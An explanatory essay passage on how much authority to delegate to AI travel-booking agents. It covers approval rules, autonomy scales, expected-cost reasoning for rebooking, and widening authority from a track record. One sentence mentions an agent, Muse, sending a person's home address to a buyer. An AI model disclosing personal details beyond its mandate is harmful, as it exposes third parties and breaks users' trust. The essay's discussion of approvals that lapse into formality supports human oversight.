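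An irreversible action can be safe to hand over if the possible loss is limited to a small amount. Few people would want to be asked before an agent buys a £15 museum ticket. But a spending cap doesn't always limit the loss. Cancelling a $580 flight involves no payment, yet replacing it might cost $900.

Automatic rule checks catch some errors before they cost money. Afar gives the example of an agent that books a flight to LAN, the airport in Lansing, Michigan, instead of LAX in Los Angeles. Checking the airport code before the agent paid would stop that purchase. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can delegate easily verified tasks without trusting whoever does them. When success is a matter of taste, a person usually has to keep giving feedback.

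A check on the agent's choice is reliable only if the preference it uses is correct. If the agent has wrongly concluded that the traveller likes small hotels, a small hotel will pass. She therefore needs to have stated the preference, or shown it through choices she made and paid for herself.

An agent can act on weaker evidence when a mistake would cost the user little money. Under the ask-or-act rule, it may book a refundable room even if it is only 80% sure that the user would want it. A low price doesn't remove the need for consent or for meeting legal requirements. An agent may not commit the user's friend to sharing a room without the friend's consent, even if the room is free.

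### How levels of automation compare

Engineers have long described delegation as a scale. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job. In the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, the computer announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At the top, the computer does the job and tells the person only if it decides they should know.

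*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can be automated to a different level. When booking a trip, an agent could therefore gather fares without supervision but still need approval to pay.

More recent scales for AI agents focus on what the user does. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role. Applied to a hotel in Lisbon, they might look like this:

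| User's role | How she gets a room |
|---|---|
| Operator | She runs the search, and the agent helps when she asks |
| Collaborator | She and the agent divide the work, and she can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks for her views along the way |
| Approver | The agent picks a room and contacts her only if it gets stuck or needs approval to pay |
| Observer | The agent books a room, and she can only watch or switch it off |

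Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. Designers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one work alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues recommend the approver level for work with many low-stakes decisions, but warn that users may approve actions without reading them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adds that when approvals become a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate.

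Level numbers don't transfer between scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3. The level can also depend on the type of product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, where users had few chances to step in before the agent finished. A traveller could therefore give two products the same instruction and have far less control over one of them.

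These scales describe how much authority an agent has, but they don't establish how much it should have for a given task. The six tests are closer to an intermediate level of autonomy described by the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in which an agent does most things alone but relies on the user for critical decisions. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a simple version called "risk-contingent autonomy". The agent sent messages automatically but waited for approval when it detected potentially sensitive information. Such a filter might have stopped Muse from sending Matt Robb's address to a buyer, if it had recognised the address as sensitive.

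### What people say they would delegate

The tasks people want to hand over are not necessarily safe to hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do*, gave each of about 1,000 Americans one of 100 tasks and asked how much of it they would leave to AI, from 1 (none) to 4 (all of it). No task averaged 3.5 or more, and the most common answer was 2 (the person leads and the AI assists).

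The survey's tasks did not include booking a trip. The closest was scheduling an important business meeting, which averaged 3, while reading bedtime stories to one's child averaged 1.8. Each average comes from only four or five answers, and the survey predates today's language models.

Across all the tasks, people were more willing to delegate when they trusted the machine's ability (a correlation of 0.52 for tasks they would otherwise do themselves), but Lubars and Tan found no statistically significant relationship between willingness to delegate and risk. People seem to have considered mainly whether the machine could do the job, and much less how bad a failure would be. A traveller who judged agents that way might let one cancel her flight because it had found her several good restaurants.

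### Ten travel tasks

The table applies the six tests to ten common tasks.

| Task | Weakest point | Safeguard | Without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching prices | The agent may stop without telling her | It reports the time of its last check | Yes |
| Making a shortlist | She can't see what it left out | She compares one price on another site | Yes |
| Holding a refundable room | The free cancellation period ends | It reminds her two days before, and holds only one room | Yes |
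| Buying within a stated cap | The cap controls the price but not the date | She names the dates and requires a fare she can change cheaply | Yes, if software checks those terms before payment |
| Buying a nonrefundable fare | One wrong guess can waste the whole fare | She confirms the dates, airports and total price | No |
| Rebooking after a cancellation | The last seat may sell before she answers | She agrees a rule beforehand | Yes, within the rule |
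| Spending loyalty points | A cap in dollars doesn't cover points | She confirms the number of points and the cash price | No |
| Cancelling a trip | She may not get the booking back at the old price | She sees the refund and today's replacement price first | No |
| Booking for a group | One person can't consent for the others | Each adult approves the dates, cost and use of personal details | Only after everyone agrees |
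| Making the baggage declaration | The agent doesn't know what is in the bag | She makes it herself | Never |

Watching prices is safe only while the agent does nothing else. According to Afar, some tools keep monitoring a route after the traveller books it, so that she can cancel and rebook if the fare falls. An agent that rebooked by itself would need permission both to cancel the first ticket and to buy the second.

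Drawing up a shortlist is safe to hand over because the traveller can check it before acting on it. Jeanne Lim, a communications manager interviewed in CNA Luxury's *AI can plan your holiday*, lets AI narrow her search, then checks prices, reviews, photos and the location on a map before she books. She has found temporarily closed restaurants among its recommendations.

Spending loyalty points is hard to delegate because their value depends on how the traveller uses them. If an agent spends 40,000 points on a $240 flight, she gets 0.6 cents a point. If it spent the same points on a $600 flight, she would get 1.5 cents a point. Her card company sees neither figure, because the only payment it handles may be for taxes.

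United says a person has to make the baggage declaration. Even if the law allowed an agent to make it, the agent would be vouching for the contents of a suitcase it hadn't packed.

### Rebooking while the traveller sleeps

Suppose the Boston traveller is in Lisbon and has to be home by Sunday 16 May. At 1 a.m. that Sunday, her airline cancels the flight and offers her a free seat on Monday. Her agent finds a nonrefundable seat on another airline that would get her home on Sunday for $400. There is a 40% chance that someone else will buy it before she wakes at 7 a.m., and the next cheapest Sunday seat costs $900.

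The agent estimates a 90% chance that she still needs to be home on Sunday. If it buys the seat and she would have been happy to fly on Monday, she loses $400, so buying has an expected cost of 0.1 × $400, or $40. If it waits and she does need the seat, there is a 40% chance that she has to pay $500 more for it, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.4 × $500, or $180.

So buying is better, and would be as long as the agent was more than about 67% sure. The threshold for a nonrefundable flight was above 99% when waiting cost almost nothing. The US 24-hour cancellation rule wouldn't help her, because she would be flying the same day.

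The agent could also phone her. Suppose there is a 30% chance she would answer within ten minutes. If the seat is equally likely to sell at any moment of the night, there is about a 1.4% chance it will sell in that time. Calling, waiting ten minutes and then buying if she doesn't answer has an expected cost of about $34, compared with $40 for buying at once. She can decide before she travels whether saving $6 is worth being woken for.

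She could settle most of the other questions then too, with a rule such as this:

1. If my flight home is cancelled, check with the airline that the news is true.
2. Accept a free replacement if it lands in Boston by midnight on Sunday and has at most one stop.
3. If there isn't one, phone me and wait ten minutes.
4. If I don't answer, buy a seat that meets the same conditions for up to $500.
5. If there is no such seat, accept the free seat on Monday, provided I can still change it, and keep phoning.
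6. Don't accept a refund for the old flight until I have a new ticket.

Asking the airline first could save her the $400. Because her flight leaves from an EU country, European rules let her choose between a refund and another flight, and the airline may have to use another carrier to get her home sooner. Taking the refund usually ends the airline's duty to find her a flight, so the agent should leave the refund until last.

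A rule like this may produce a better decision than a question at 1 a.m., because the traveller can write it when she is awake and has time to think about how a day's delay would affect her. The agent also doesn't have to treat her silence as approval, since she has already approved any purchase within the rule.

But rules fail in situations their author didn't anticipate. In *AI travel agents?*, the journalist John Thornhill describes being in New Zealand when his flight home through Abu Dhabi was cancelled because of an American and Israeli attack on Iran. Prices surged, and a booking on Expedia buffered for hours before timing out. He and his wife eventually paid £1,770 each to fly through Vancouver and Toronto, whereas an agent with a £500 cap would have bought nothing.

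The new route also meant Thornhill needed permission to enter Canada. The top search result was a sponsored link to a service that charged C$99 to help with the application, while the official site charged C$7. A rebooking rule should therefore require the agent to ask the traveller before adding a country to the route. Thornhill would have had time to answer, because his original flight did not leave until the following week.

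Waiting may become riskier as agents spread. If an airline cancels a flight with 200 passengers and many of them have agents that buy automatically, the remaining seats could sell out within seconds, before anyone could finish a ten-minute phone call.

### Widening authority with a good record

A traveller might start by approving everything her agent does, then give it more freedom as it proves reliable. If it makes 20 cheap hotel bookings without a mistake, she can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 14%. This figure comes from the formula (1 − ε)^N = 5%, where N is the number of independent successes and ε is the upper limit on the failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) applies this formula to AI agents.

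Whether a 14% failure rate is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. If undoing a wrong room booking costs £5, the expected loss is about 70p, less than the £1 that a question costs the traveller in the earlier example, so she can reasonably let the agent book such rooms without asking. With a £600 nonrefundable fare, the same failure rate would mean an expected loss of about £83.

Even the 14% applies only to similar bookings. Suppose all 20 were for single rooms in British cities, and she now wants to book flights to Tokyo for four people, with a change of planes. The agent could get a child's passport name wrong, miss a visa requirement or allow too little time for the connection, and none of these errors was possible in the hotel bookings. If the 20 bookings were all at the same hotel, they would be weak evidence even about other hotels, because errors in repeated actions tend to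 be related.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each type of action. Each record should include proposals that the user corrected or rejected, since recording only completed actions makes the agent look more reliable than it is. The book mentions one practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once users approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that figure. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) also uses how often people had to correct the agent as a starting point for widening its authority, but requires a person to authorise each increase explicitly, however good the record.

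Most travellers book too few expensive trips to build up a useful record, but they can collect evidence without risking money. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes a "shadow" mode, in which software records what the agent would have done without doing it. A traveller could book her own flights for a year while the agent noted its choices, then look at where they differed from hers. A company could do the same with thousands of willing customers. This would test the agent's judgment, but not whether it can complete an airline's checkout without selecting the wrong date. CHAP's next stage, a trial in which a person reviews every result, would test that.

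An agent's track record can also expire when the developer replaces its language model, because the earlier successes came from a different system. The new model may choose much more expensive rooms, as some models did in Kireyev's hotel test. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that expired or irrelevant evidence can't justify giving an agent more authority, and that it may be right to reduce authority faster than it grew. If an agent booked even one flight for the wrong week, the traveller would have reason enough to start approving flights again.

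Some evidence of how people widen authority in practice comes from programming rather than travel. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

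Letting an agent work and interrupting it when something goes wrong suits programming, where tasks have many steps and a person can usually undo a bad one. It works less well for booking a flight, because the most important step is a single payment, and interrupting the agent after it has paid is too late. A traveller who books four trips a year also gets far less practice than a programmer at noticing when something is going wrong.

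### The case for giving agents more freedom

A traveller who values her time at £40 an hour and spends three hours comparing flights has used £120 worth of time. If an agent's mistakes would cost her £20 on average, she is better off letting it book. She makes mistakes too, so the fair comparison is between the agent's record and her own. Feng and colleagues note that users can make the result worse by intervening when the information is too complex for them to follow.

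Anthropic argues that existing models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Anthropic sells AI agents, and its evidence comes largely from coding, but the argument applies well to the parts of a trip that cost little and can be undone, such as hotel searches, which a user doesn't need to approve one by one.

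For some people, booking travel without an agent is much worse than tedious. A blind traveller may find that a booking site doesn't work with her screen reader, and someone who has difficulty using his hands may find 60 clicks exhausting. Either might have to ask a relative for help and give up some privacy and independence. Each extra confirmation takes them more effort than it takes other people, which is a reason to group questions and let them answer by voice.

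An agent's mistakes can be more serious for disabled travelers. A wheelchair user can't use a hotel room that is up a flight of stairs. An agent can take over more of the searching and form-filling for her, but it should treat step-free access as a requirement and get the hotel to confirm it, since the listing may be wrong. She should decide what the agent tells the hotel about her disability.

An agent could help a traveller who doesn't read Portuguese by reading a cancellation notice in Lisbon and dealing with the airline for her. But she would be relying on the agent's own translation to check its work. The agent should therefore show her the dates, times and prices directly from the seller's page, since she can read those without knowing Portuguese. A refundable fare would give her time to have someone else read the rest.

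Lack of time is also a good reason to delegate. A nurse coming off a night shift may never get round to comparing fares, and a decent flight found by an agent is better for her than no holiday at all. But some people enjoy planning a trip and may want to keep even the tasks an agent could do safely.
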